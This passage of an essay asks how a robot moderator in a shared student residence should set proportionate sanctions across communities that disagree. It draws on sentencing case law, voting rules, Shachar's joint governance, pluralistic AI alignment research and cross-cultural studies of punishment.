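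Three judges of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out the sentence. *Location, Location, Location* (2007) reports that their first ruling called it a legal error to rely on community-specific characteristics such as population density. The full court then reheard the case and upheld the sentence by ten votes to four, relying only on the need for deterrence. The judges were too divided to rule on density. The Department of Justice's *Cavera v. United States*, a brief from April 2009, reports that the court let judges consider whether a crime has more impact in one place than another, but agreed with Sifton that "local mores" would not be an appropriate factor. Sonia Sotomayor, then a judge on the court, dissented, arguing that the commission had deliberately chosen not to vary sentences by the guns' destination and that the evidence about profits in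 New York was weak. *Take It To The Banc* (2008) quotes the majority as accepting that sentences may vary substantially when appeals courts defer to trial judges, a "necessary cost" of making the guidelines advisory.

The court's distinction between local facts and local mores would be useful to a designer. A robot with one standard could respond more severely to loud music at three in the morning in a house with thin walls because the noise wakes more people there, but not merely because the residents disapprove of noise more than others do. The distinction is much harder to draw for insults. The harm from a remark, unlike the damage from a bullet, depends largely on what people there take it to mean, which is a matter of local mores. The robot will misjudge the harm if it ignores those mores, but if it considers them, it lets the community help decide how serious the wrong was. It can still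 take the sanction for that degree of seriousness from the common scale.

Judges also disagree about how much local facts may count against one person. In Puerto Rico, a judge sentenced Emiliano Flores-González, a 19-year-old with no criminal record, to 48 months for possessing a pistol altered to fire as a machine gun. The guidelines recommended 24 to 30 months. The judge cited gun violence across the island and played a video of an unrelated massacre, but did not claim that this crime was more harmful than similar ones. The First Circuit split three to three in *United States v. Flores-González* (2023), which left the sentence in place. Three judges thought that the place of a crime is part of the individual case, and that ignoring it would mean pretending the crime happened in "a hypothetical average jurisdiction." The other three objected that he got the extra 18 months because he was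 in Puerto Rico, not because of anything about him or how he committed the crime. A resident could make the same objection if the robot doubled its response to his first insult because there had been more conflict than usual in the house that month.

Federal judges in the U.S. share sentencing guidelines, but the Sentencing Commission's *Inter-District Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* found that differences between districts had persisted 13 years after *Booker*. Copies of the same software should apply a standard more consistently than hundreds of judges do, so uneven application is a weaker objection to a common standard for robots. But consistency is worth much less if the standard is wrong, and someone still has to decide what goes into it.

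### From votes to a standard

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) is an early attempt to pool people's moral judgments for use by driverless cars. Philosophers have argued about ethical principles for centuries without settling them, so the paper proposes aggregating people's opinions instead. People compare pairs of outcomes, such as a car killing its passengers or killing a pedestrian. The system learns a model of each person's preferences from their answers, then combines these into one model of everybody's. When the car meets a new dilemma, it uses the combined model to predict how people would rank the options, and applies a voting rule. The training data were 18 million comparisons that 1.3 million people made on a website called Moral Machine. The car would hold this vote only if the law did not already dictate what to do.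 A regulator could use the same method, with voters comparing sanctions for a given wrong.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters under their model, which gives each option x a typical value μ_x plus random noise. Any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support will make the option with the highest μ_x a winner. But the difficult part comes before the vote, when the model reduces everyone's views to one number per option plus noise. This discards the fact that the views came from two communities that disagree.

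Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, want designers to choose the aggregation rule openly, using social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. They give an example in which 23 voters rank three options. Here are their ballots, with sanctions for an insult in place of the letters A, B and C:

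| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Private word | Public rebuke | Report |
| 4 | Private word | Report | Public rebuke |
| 9 | Public rebuke | Report | Private word |
| 4 | Report | Private word | Public rebuke |
| 2 | Report | Public rebuke | Private word |

Three voting rules produce three different winners from the same 23 people's rankings of the sanctions. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. The report wins with 25 points, against 24 for the public rebuke and 20 for the private word. Instant runoff eliminates the report, which has the fewest first places, and the private word then beats the public rebuke by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options in pairs. Majorities prefer the private word to the public rebuke (12 to 11), the public rebuke to the report (13 to 10), and the report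 to the private word (15 to 8). Because these preferences form a cycle, the rule drops the narrowest majority, and the public rebuke wins.

A better rule would not remove the difficulty entirely. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can meet four modest conditions. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings, produce a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options only by how people rank those two. In practice, designers have to relax the last condition, which they can do in many ways.

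The circle in the example arises because people care about the form of a sanction as well as its severity. Eight of the 23 voters put the public rebuke last, although it is neither the mildest nor the most severe option, perhaps because they hate public shaming. If everyone cared only about severity and preferred options closer to their ideal, no circle could arise.

### Nine hundred people and one hundred

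Even then, a designer who pools opinions has to decide how much weight each one gets. Suppose a thousand people rate how severely a robot should respond to a public insult, on a scale from 0 to 10. The 900 members of one community all say 3, and the 100 members of another all say 7. The mean is (900 × 3 + 100 × 7) / 1,000 = 3.4, and the median is 3. If the designer gives each community equal weight, the result is (3 + 7) / 2 = 5.

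| Rule | Result | Distance from what the 900 want | Distance from what the 100 want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all people | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean of all people | 3.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Equal weight for each community | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The median minimizes the total distance between the result and what people wanted, while equal weighting minimizes the distance for whoever is worst served. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice between an option worth 2 to everyone and an option worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Both options have the same average, so someone who wants the highest average has no reason to prefer either. A more egalitarian rule, which multiplies people's values instead of adding them, favours the option worth 2 to everyone.

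If w is the smaller community's weight in an average, the result is 3 + 4w. Counting people equally makes w = 0.1, and counting communities equally makes w = 0.5. No vote has settled w, and holding one would not help much, because the designer would first have to decide how to weight the votes. If people vote as individuals, the 900 can insist on 0.1. If each community has one vote, the result is a tie. Equal weighting also depends on what counts as a community. If the 100 split into two equally weighted associations of 50, the result rises from 5 to about 5.7, although nobody has changed their mind. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) rightly conclude in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* that deciding which populations to include, and how to weight them, requires policy choices and can't be left to statistics.

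How much weight each community should get depends partly on why people are consulted. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) aims for results as close as possible to an approximate ethical truth, so votes count as evidence of that truth. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large group, but errors that come from shared customs do not. If the 900 all learned their answer from the same tradition, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 900 independent opinions, which is a reason to give them less than 90% of the weight. But if people vote because they have a right to a say in rules that bind them, it is hard to justify giving a member of the larger community a ninth of the influence of a member of the smaller one.

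People may also rate dishonestly. Conitzer and colleagues describe an evaluator who thinks a response deserves 3 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0, he lowers the mean from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 he wants, but the median stays at 6 whatever he reports. In the thousand-person example, if the 100 all report 10 instead of 7, the mean rises only from 3.4 to 3.7, while the equally weighted result rises from 5 to 6.5. The median doesn't move, so it is the safest rule against exaggeration, but the smaller community's views make no difference under it.

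A designer who ignores all this will still end up using some rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, asks people which of two responses is better and then fits a score r to each response so that

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, this method ranks responses exactly as a Borda count would. A team that trains a regulator on pairwise choices between sanctions could therefore end up with a Borda count without having chosen one. The Borda count tends to favour compromises that few people strongly dislike over sharply divisive options. It is also sensitive to near-duplicates, so listing five wordings of the same rebuke could change which sanction ranks first. When the scores have to come from a limited set of features, the method can rank one option above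 another even if every rater prefers the other. If each person makes only one comparison, the method can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split between strong opposing views. Under some conditions, a second comparison from each person is enough to distinguish them.

Halpern and colleagues also describe maximal lotteries, which choose at random when majority preferences form a cycle. For the 23 ballots, the robot would give a public rebuke with probability 7/11, a private word with probability 3/11, and a report with probability 1/11. This may be a sensible way for a chatbot to answer a disputed question. But if a regulator used it, two people who made the same remark could receive different sanctions by chance, and one of the main reasons for a single standard was to treat them alike.

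Conitzer and colleagues suggest another option: building separate systems for groups that strongly disagree, much as friends who can't agree on a restaurant might go to different ones. If the 100 live in their own residence, this would give them a 7 and the 900 a 3, so everyone would have what they asked for. Supporters of the pooled view then need to explain why the 100 should accept anything else. They can't do that by counting votes. They have to argue for uniformity itself, and that argument is strong where the two communities share a building and weaker where they rarely meet.

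### What principle can fix

The principled view doesn't require deciding how much each voter counts, and it can protect people whom a majority despises. Ratto and colleagues, who want AI systems to represent many perspectives, still think that rights should limit which of those perspectives a system may act on. Anyone who pools votes and accepts such limits has already adopted part of the principled view.

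Somebody still has to choose the principles and decide what happens when they conflict. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating each principle as a voter that ranks the options by how well they satisfy it. If the principle of protecting victims favours a public rebuke and the principle of not humiliating anyone favours a private word, the outcome depends on their weights. The dispute is then about how much each principle counts rather than how much each person counts. That may be progress, since the designer can give reasons for the weights and other people can criticise them.

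Cardinal proportionality, the severity of the scale as a whole, poses a more serious difficulty. How widely people share rankings of wrongs is a question for evidence, but even a proof that Houses A and B rank their wrongs correctly would not show which house has the right scale. If von Hirsch is right that the blame a penalty expresses is partly a convention, the philosopher who proved the rankings correct may have no further argument to offer. A company that sells a robot with a "universal" scale has to take its overall severity from somewhere, and the obvious source is the place where its designers live. Even the uniform federal guidelines reflect an average of one country.

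Defenders of the principled view can reply that principle still rules out extremes. Nobody needs to know the local conventions to see that locking a student out of the building on a freezing night is too severe a response to a sarcastic remark, because the cold hurts him whatever the lockout is meant to express. At the other extreme, a robot that answers months of racial abuse with a quiet reminder treats the abuse as trivial, and the victim can reasonably object even if everyone else in the house is satisfied. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights bans cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment, with no exception for places where it is customary.

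This reply works, but it establishes only a range, while the principled view was supposed to justify a single standard. In the thousand-person example, principled reasons might rule out a 0 and a 10 but not a 3 or a 7. A defender could then say that any point within the range will do as long as everyone uses the same one, just as people can drive on either side of the road as long as they all choose the same side.

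The comparison fails where a sanction consists mostly of blame, because blame expresses an opinion of someone and driving on the left does not. If the robot responds to an insult at severity 5 everywhere, the 900, who expect a 3, will think the offender did something much worse. The 100, who expect a 7, will think the insult was minor. The robot has then imposed the same sanction on both offenders but blamed one far more than the other. A single scale is therefore easier to defend for fines and lockouts, which burden people about equally wherever they live, than for rebukes, where treating like cases alike may require different wording in different communities.

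## The case for shared limits with local variation

If principle can rule out the extremes of a severity scale but cannot determine a point between them, designers could let each community choose its own, which is the pluralist view. In the student residence, the university would set the most severe sanction that any house may let its robot impose for a given wrong. Within that limit, each house would choose the range of sanctions it finds fitting. Another rule would cover cases involving members of several communities. Where that rule gives no answer, the robot would hand the decision to people.

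A ceiling requires much less agreement than a complete standard for every robot. Residents who disagree about whether an insult deserves a private word or a public rebuke can still agree that nobody should be left outside in the cold overnight for it.

### The margin of appreciation

European human rights law has worked in roughly this way for half a century. In 1971, English courts convicted Richard Handyside, the publisher of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, under the obscenity laws, fined him, and ordered the destruction of the copies police had seized. The book gave frank advice about sex and drugs to readers aged 12 to 18. Translations of the Danish original circulated freely in most of the Council of Europe's member states, and authorities in Northern Ireland took no action against the English edition. Handyside brought a case against the United Kingdom, arguing that the conviction violated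 his freedom of expression, which a state may restrict only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society."

In the 1976 *Handyside case*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the applicant by 13 votes to 1. The judges found no uniform European conception of morals. They reasoned that national authorities, who are in constant contact with life in their own countries, are usually better placed than an international judge to say what the protection of morals requires. Each state therefore has a margin of appreciation, or room to judge for itself whether a restriction or penalty is necessary. But the Court keeps the final say. It checks whether a state's reasons are relevant and sufficient, and whether the penalty is proportionate to its aim.

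Handyside pointed out that most of Europe had allowed the book. The Court replied that this didn't put England in breach, because each country had judged its own situation. By the same reasoning, a house whose robot rebukes people publicly hasn't exceeded its authority just because nineteen other houses prefer a private word. The Court also held that the Convention never obliges a state to penalise expression, so the Northern Irish authorities were free to leave the book alone. Under the margin of appreciation, then, a state may restrict expression only up to a point and need not restrict it at all.

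Somebody has to set the ceiling, and anyone who dislikes it can ask why that person's views should bind everyone else. The European judges could answer that the states had given them the job by treaty and that they had to publish their reasons. A company that sells robots has no such mandate, but a university has a better claim to one, especially if residents elect some of the people who decide. Bias also does less damage in a ceiling than in a complete standard, because each house still makes most of the choices.

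How strictly reviewers apply the ceiling matters just as much. The European Commission of Human Rights, which considered Handyside's complaint before the Court did, found no violation of his freedom of expression by eight votes to five, with one abstention. The majority thought the Court should check only whether the English judges had acted reasonably, in good faith and within their margin. The minority wanted the Court to measure the book directly against the Convention. Reviewers who followed the majority's approach could excuse a house that sincerely believes in harsh punishment. The minority's approach could gradually lead reviewers to impose a single standard. The Court refused to take the national judges' place, but it considered the book's contents and the age of its readers.

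A designer can avoid some of this difficulty by writing part of the ceiling as a plain prohibition. If no robot may lock anyone out of the building, nobody has to judge whether a house that wants to do so is acting in good faith. But a list of prohibitions can't settle whether losing the common room for three days is too harsh a penalty for a sarcastic remark, so the university would still need reviewers.

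### Joint governance

A ceiling does not help a victim whose community ignores the wrong done to her. In *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies*, the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar (2000) offers a remedy for a similar problem. She shares Okin's concern about differences of power within minority groups. States usually either keep all authority over an area such as family law or give it all to the group. A woman with little power in her community then has to choose between her rights as a citizen and her place in the group.

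Shachar's alternative, joint governance, rests on a "no monopoly" rule, under which neither the state nor the group may alone govern an area of life that matters greatly to both. She divides each area into submatters, separate legal questions that must all be answered to resolve a dispute. The state controls some submatters and the group controls others. She lists criminal justice among the areas that could work this way, but her main example is divorce.

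Under Orthodox Jewish law, a husband can refuse his wife a religious divorce, which prevents her from remarrying within the faith. Some husbands demand money or custody of the children in exchange for consent. Shachar would let the community decide who counts as married, while the state decides how to divide the property. Suppose a couple has $10,000 and no children, and state law gives each of them half after a year's separation, whether or not the religious marriage has ended. The husband can't get more than $5,000, so he gains no money by refusing the divorce.

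The husband might still refuse a divorce out of spite, so Shachar adds an opt-out. If the community fails to provide a remedy within a set period, the wife can turn to the state for one that the state and the community have defined in advance. Group leaders who don't want to lose authority would then have a reason to find a solution themselves. Events in New York give this some support. In 1983, some of the most conservative Orthodox leaders asked the state to act against husbands who withheld a divorce, because growing numbers of women were leaving the community.

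In the residence, each house could decide what counts as an insult and whether the robot responds in private or in public. The university would control the ceiling, access to the building, and a separate route for complaints. If a younger woman complained about remarks that the older men in her house call teasing, and the house did nothing for a week, she could go to the university. The university would then owe her a remedy the houses had agreed to beforehand, such as a meeting with the man who made the remarks or a move to another corridor. This arrangement would guarantee residents a minimum level of protection, which the margin of appreciation does not.

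Shachar's preferred version of joint governance would need a change before anyone used it for punishment. *Transformative accommodation*, a chapter of her 2001 book, describes the state and the group competing for the loyalty of people who belong to both. In the book's conclusion, Shachar envisages individuals choosing their own jurisdictions. This choice can help a wife whose husband won't release her from their marriage. But in a case about an insult, the offender would choose the more lenient authority and the victim the harsher one. Only the person wronged should therefore be able to opt out. Opting out should bring her help rather than a heavier penalty for the offender, because otherwise the robot would again be applying the victim's standard.

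Critics have also questioned how the two authorities would affect each other. *Transforming Transformative Accommodation* examines maintenance suits by Palestinian-Muslim wives in Israel's sharia courts and civil family courts, and argues that each system changes the other. The university can't assume, then, that only the houses will adapt. Its staff might gradually come to see the houses' habits as normal, which is a good reason to write the ceiling down. Cohen (2011), in *The politics and risks of the new legal pluralism in the domain of intimacy*, criticises the case for transformative accommodation when it takes the form of status-based law, where the rules depend on a person's religious community. A residence can avoid that form by attaching each set of rules to a building.

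### Three ranges with no sanction in common

When a case involves several communities and one hosts the others, the robot can apply the host's standard within the ceiling. The choice is harder when there is no host. Suppose three communities share a residence on equal terms. Call them A, B and C, though their views differ from those of the people at the dinner. They rate responses to a public insult from 0 to 10, where 0 is no response, 2 is a private word, 4 is a public rebuke, 6 is a report to the office and 8 is a week's suspension from the common rooms. A accepts anything from 1 to 4, B from 3 to 6, and C from 5 to 8.

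If someone from A insults someone from B, a sanction of 3 or 4 will satisfy both communities. Between B and C, a sanction of 5 or 6 will. No sanction satisfies both A and C, so none can satisfy all three. The robot can detect this by comparing the highest minimum (here 5) with the lowest maximum (here 4). A sanction that suits everyone exists only if the highest minimum is no greater than the lowest maximum.

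Here is how far each possible response would fall outside what each community accepts:

| Rule | Sanction | Distance from A's range | Distance from B's range | Distance from C's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest sanction that any community accepts | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Ceiling of 6, and the house chooses 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ceiling of 6, and the house chooses 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Referral to people | Unknown until they decide | – | – | – |

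People can add to the mildest sanction later, whereas nobody can take back a public shaming. But choosing the mildest sanction favours offenders over victims. A resident from C who has heard her family insulted would get a response four points below the least she could take seriously. The rule also gets weaker as the house becomes more diverse, because each new community can lower the sanction but never raise it. The victim's standard has the opposite problem, since each newcomer could only make the rules stricter. The participants in Wagstaff and Preece's study, who leaned towards the stronger punishment when a violation was severe, would probably not accept the mildest response to a serious insult as final. It makes more sense as a first step, with the robot speaking to the offender immediately and people deciding later whether to do more.

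The ceiling of 6 prevents C from imposing suspension but leaves it a choice between 5 and 6. It doesn't settle the dispute between A and C, because the gap between their ranges is between 4 and 5. The university could end the dispute by lowering the ceiling to 4, but then C would have no sanction that it considers adequate. The ceiling must be at least 5 for all three communities to keep some choice. It need not be high enough to satisfy every community in every case, because its purpose is to prevent excessive sanctions, such as a 9 or a 10 for an insult, even if a community would accept nothing lower.

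The house still has to choose between 4 and 5. Arithmetic doesn't settle the choice, because the distances from A's range and C's range add up to 1 at every point from 4 to 5. Choosing 4.5 would leave both communities equally dissatisfied.

With referral, the robot would ask the speaker to stop, check on the person he insulted, and pass the case to the warden. The warden faces the same three ranges, but he can do more than pick a number. The ranges describe what people accept for a typical insult, and he can find out what was unusual about this one. C might accept a 4 if the speaker had just endured a worse remark himself, and A might accept a 5 if people had already warned him twice. The speaker might also apologise, which could satisfy everyone better than any point on the scale.

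If the warden comes from A and always decides on 4, referral only moves the dispute, and the house would get A's standard after a delay. Having two people from different communities decide together would reduce this risk, as would publishing their reasons and allowing appeals. Their decisions could also serve as precedents, so that the robot would eventually handle similar cases without asking.

Referral burdens victims too. Shachar warns that making each woman fight her own case is slow and expensive and can lead her community to ostracise her, so she may give up. A referral system should therefore require very little of the person wronged, who might only have to agree when the robot offers to pass the matter on.

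### Three kinds of pluralism and one sanction

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a language model could reflect the variety of human views. These were meant for chatbots, which can give long answers, whereas a regulator has to impose one sanction on one person.

An Overton pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. For a question x, the model should produce the whole set

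W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A chatbot asked what an insult deserves could explain the case for each of a private word, a public rebuke and a report. A robot in the common room can't respond both privately and publicly. But it could use this kind of pluralism when it refers a case, by giving the warden a short account of which responses people would defend and why.

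A steerable model takes a perspective along with the question and gives an answer that faithfully reflects it. If that perspective is the house's standard, this is close to what the pluralist wants beneath the ceiling. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must decide which perspectives the model may adopt. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes steerable pluralism as emphasising "user sovereignty," which makes sense when someone wants help with an essay, but much less when the person talking to the machine has just insulted somebody, because he would steer it to 0. So the house should do the steering, before any particular case arises.

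It is also hard to verify that a robot has been steered faithfully toward a community's values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how closely language models follow the values of different organisations when they make decisions. In one domain, models that scored very differently on this measure were about equally accurate in their final decisions. A robot could likewise match a house's past sanctions while weighing the wrong considerations, and residents might notice only when an unusual case came up.

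The third kind, distributional pluralism, requires the model to give each answer as often as people in a chosen population would. In the notation of Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, the condition is

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where M is the model, H stands for the humans and g is the population they come from. Suppose half the residents think a public insult deserves a private word, 30% favour a public rebuke and 20% a report. A distributionally pluralistic robot would treat each offender by lottery, with those probabilities. Over a hundred insults it would represent the residents very accurately, but, as with maximal lotteries, chance would decide how it treated each offender. If one resident in fifty wanted offenders locked out overnight, the robot would do that to about one in fifty. Sorensen and colleagues themselves say that randomness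 is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and suggest that a limit on what counts as reasonable could keep harmful answers out. A ceiling would do that, but it would still leave a lottery beneath it.

A model can match a population's overall opinion exactly and still be badly wrong about the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of people in one group choose option A, and 20% do in another group of equal size. A model that reverses the two groups' figures still matches the overall 50%. A distribution of opinion is more useful to a regulator as information. It could show which sanctions hardly anyone objects to and when residents are too divided for the robot to act alone.

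Wu and Bodhwani separate the question of what a system should do with disagreement from the question of whose judgments define success. Answering those questions doesn't settle who has the right to choose, which Ratto and colleagues consider for AI agents that can act as well as talk. They argue that choosing the social role or position a system reasons from is a governance decision, and that the system shouldn't simply infer it from what a user writes. They want the system to record why it adopted a position, what it assumed and whether anyone contested the choice, and they want designers to specify how disagreement ends, for instance by a vote, arbitration or passing the case to someone else. So a robot that rebukes a resident under the house's standard should be able to show him when the house meeting adopted that standard and how to challenge it.

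Other recent designs leave the decision to the machine. In *Whispers of Many Shores*, Feng, Chan and colleagues (2025) built a system that answers questions by consulting several "cultural experts," versions of a language model tuned to different cultures. It chooses experts whose profiles are close to a combination of the user's profile and the topic. If none is close enough, it groups the experts into clusters and consults those closest to the centre of the cluster nearest to the user. They demonstrated the system with 100 simulated users from 20 countries. An approximate answer may be good enough for an essay, but a regulator using this method would punish someone from an unfamiliar community by the standard of whichever community looked most similar. A pluralist would want the machine to ask a person in such cases.

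Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, builds on an architecture called Jiminy, which takes into account the arguments and preferences of stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement. When no action complies with everyone's norms, Jiminy resolves the dilemma itself. For the insult involving A, B and C, such a system could pick one sanction and show the argument that led to it, which is better than a score that nobody can inspect. But C's members might understand why the machine chose a 4 and still object that it argued on their behalf without letting them take part in the decision.

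### Whether a machine should punish at all

A stronger view than the pluralist one is that a machine should not punish anyone, even mildly, where communities dispute the standard. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* supplies some of the reasoning, although its authors, Ruchen Wen and Tom Williams, want robots to be able to call out violations. In their simplest model, the moral benefit of a robot's remark is the sum, over everyone who hears it, of

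|S_a − S_i| − |S_a − S_c|

Here S_a is how severe the violation actually was, S_i is how severe listener i thinks it was, and S_c is the severity the remark conveys. The remark does good if it brings people closer to the truth. Suppose the robot conveys a severity of 3 to a listener who thinks the insult was a 6. If the true value is 3, the benefit is 3 − 0 = 3. If the true value is 6, the benefit is 0 − 3 = −3, and the robot has misled someone who was right. The robot can't tell which case it is in without knowing S_a, which is what the communities dispute. Wen and Williams assume in their model that the robot already knows the norms, and they say it is an open question where the norms should come from.

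They also worry about "norm policing", and want researchers to avoid turning robots into surveillance machines or tools that law enforcement and oppressive states could misuse. Limiting how severely a robot can punish gives little protection against this. Hangzhou's traffic robots only give spoken warnings, but they have to watch everyone at the junction to do so. A pluralist who takes the worry seriously has to limit how much the robot watches as well as how severely it punishes.

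Referral can make the problem worse, because the robot has to listen for insults in order to refer them, and each referral puts somebody's name in front of an authority. A private word that the robot then forgets is a sanction, but it involves less policing than a report, even if the report leads to no sanction. The robot could instead wait until a resident asks for help, and keep no record of anything else it hears. Wen and Williams give another reason to wait: a victim may not want anyone to speak for her, because this can make her look incompetent and take away her chance to defend herself.

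The view that machines should abstain faces a problem, because doing nothing is also a response. In the example with three ranges, a response of 0 falls outside what every community accepts, even the most lenient. A defender can reply that the ranges describe what should happen to the offender, and that the people in the room can handle that without a robot. This is a good reply when twelve people are at the table, but it is weaker when the robot is the only witness or when nobody in the house dares to correct the man who made the remark.

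Strict abstention is also hard to carry out. If the robot asks the woman whether she is all right while the offender is present, it has already expressed disapproval, which is a very mild sanction. A more workable rule for contested cases would allow the robot to say a few words, and only if the person wronged asks it to. People would handle any response that imposes a burden.

Anyone who adopts such a rule must also decide how much disagreement makes a standard contested. If a single dissenting group is enough, offenders can avoid the robot's intervention by claiming to belong to one. If the rule requires an even split, a minority's objections will rarely count. How much this choice matters in practice depends on how often communities' ranges overlap. The robot will seldom need to call the warden if they nearly always do, but if they seldom do, it will call him so often that it adds little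 for its price.

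## How far communities disagree about proportionate punishment

How often a robot would have to call the warden depends on how far communities disagree about punishment. Researchers have studied this by asking people to rank crimes, rate responses to everyday rudeness, and spend real money on punishing strangers. No single study covers all five parts of a punishment standard, but together they give a fair idea of where people agree. People agree most about how to rank clear wrongs, less about how readily to punish, and least about what form a response should take and about acts that only some consider wrong.

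### Ranking clear wrongs

Some legal theorists have doubted that people could agree even on a ranking. In 1992, David Dolinko challenged readers to rank six crimes by seriousness, including insider trading, killing someone through careless driving, possessing a small amount of cocaine, and burning a cross outside the home of black people who had just moved to a white area. Jones, Robinson and Kurzban (2007), in *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice*, reply that skeptics like him confuse the ranking of cases with the severity of the whole scale, a distinction von Hirsch also makes. People can disagree about whether the worst case deserves death, life imprisonment or fifteen years in prison and still agree about how to rank the rest.

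The most striking evidence for a shared ranking comes from a study that Robinson and Kurzban, in *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, published in 2007. They asked people to rank 24 short descriptions of crimes by how much punishment each deserved, and measured agreement with a statistic called Kendall's W. Suppose m people rank n cases. Add up the ranks that each case receives, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

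W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if every item's ranks add up to the same total. Robinson and Kurzban's participants reached 0.95. Jones and colleagues note that people reach about the same figure when comparing the brightness of groups of spots. Readers of a travel magazine who ranked eight destinations reached 0.52, and economists who ranked the top twenty journals in their own field reached 0.095.

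W depends only on how communities rank offences, so it doesn't measure differences in how severely they punish them. The two imaginary student houses rank dirty dishes, loud music and a public insult in the same order. The rank totals are 2, 4 and 6, so S = 8 and W = (12 × 8) / (4 × 24) = 1. This indicates perfect agreement, even though House B suspends people for an insult and House A only rebukes them.

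Jones and colleagues also cite Graeme Newman's 1976 comparison of six cultures, which found "general agreement in ranks across all countries." They conclude that people share detailed intuitions about blame across cultures, and that evolution probably explains why.

Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2010), in *Some Realism about Punishment Naturalism (with Responses)*, object that this view ignores research showing deep disagreement about which acts are wrong and how wrong they are. Americans disagree about whether it is murder for a battered woman to kill her sleeping husband, or for a man to kill an attacker when he could easily have run away. They also disagree about whether a student who keeps having sex with a woman while she repeatedly objects is a rapist, and whether friends may share digital copies of songs.

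The dispute narrowed when Robinson, Jones and Kurzban explained how the 24 descriptions came about. *A Core of Agreement* (Braman, Kahan and Hoffman, 2010) quotes their explanation that the descriptions relied only on "principles that we knew were deeply embedded intuitions of near unanimity." For fraud, the study used a shop clerk who shortchanges a customer, because nearly everyone expects the right change, and avoided deceptions that depend on what a particular culture expects of a bargain. Braman and colleagues answer that a study which leaves out the features people argue about cannot predict what different people will see as wrong in real life. They cite experiments by Mark Alicke in which people's values influenced whether they thought an act was voluntary or had caused the harm. People who agree that murder is the worst crime can therefore still disagree about whether a particular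 killing was murder.

Braman and colleagues are right that 0.95 is not the level of agreement a court or a robot would ordinarily meet. The figure is still informative, because someone as sceptical as Dolinko would hardly have expected people to agree so closely on the order of any 24 crimes. The evidence for disagreement also comes from selected cases. Battered wives and acquaintance rape are famous controversies, and people's division over them doesn't show how often they disagree about less famous ones. Neither side drew its cases at random from the wrongs people commit, so neither can say what proportion of those wrongs people agree about.

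Robinson and Kurzban claim agreement only about a core of wrongdoing: physical aggression, taking things without consent, and deception in transactions. *Disagreements about Justice* (2013), a book chapter, reports two studies suggesting that agreement breaks down as cases move away from that core. In the student residence, shoving someone or stealing a laptop belongs to the core, but a public insult does not. Whether a remark is an insult at all depends on the kind of local expectation that the 24 descriptions left out. The robot could therefore rely on the best-documented agreement when someone steals from the fridge, but would have little agreement to rely on when someone seems to insult another resident at dinner.

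### How readily and how severely to punish

Communities that agree on how crimes rank in seriousness can still disagree about how long the sentences should be. Robinson, in *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, accepts that people don't agree on a specific sentence for each case. But he argues that once a society has a limited range of punishments and a large number of distinguishable cases, each case must get a specific sentence. Suppose two countries agree that a certain crime is the twelfth least serious of 24, and each spaces its sentences evenly up to its maximum. The crime gets 7.5 years in a country where the maximum is 15 years, and 15 years in one where it is 30.

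Spacing the sentences evenly is an extra assumption, though. A country could keep the same order and the same maximum but reserve sentences above two years for the five worst crimes. So people who agree on the ranking and the maximum may still disagree about most of the scale. *Disagreements about Justice* adds that some people prefer harsher punishment for all crimes and others prefer milder punishment, which obscures their agreement about relative blame. For a regulator, this difference in preferred severity is also a disagreement, because it has to impose one particular sanction.

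*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) is the widest experimental comparison of how readily people punish. The study covered 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents, including foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya, fishers in Colombia and wage workers in Missouri. In its third-party punishment game, Player 1 receives a day's local wages and decides how much to give to Player 2, who has no say. Player 3 receives half a day's wages and, before learning what Player 1 gave, decides for each possible gift whether to pay a fifth of that money to punish Player 1.

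If the sum is $100 and Player 1 gives away $10, the three players end up with $90, $10 and $50. If Player 3 punishes Player 1, the three end up with $60, $10 and $40. The players are anonymous and play only once, so Player 3 has nothing to gain by punishing.

In every population, more people punished as the gift shrank from half the money towards nothing. But the populations differed greatly in how many people punished at all. About two-thirds of Player 3s overall would pay to punish someone who gave nothing. The proportion was around 28% among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania, and over 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya. Sex, age, education, household size, income and wealth could not explain most of the variation between populations.

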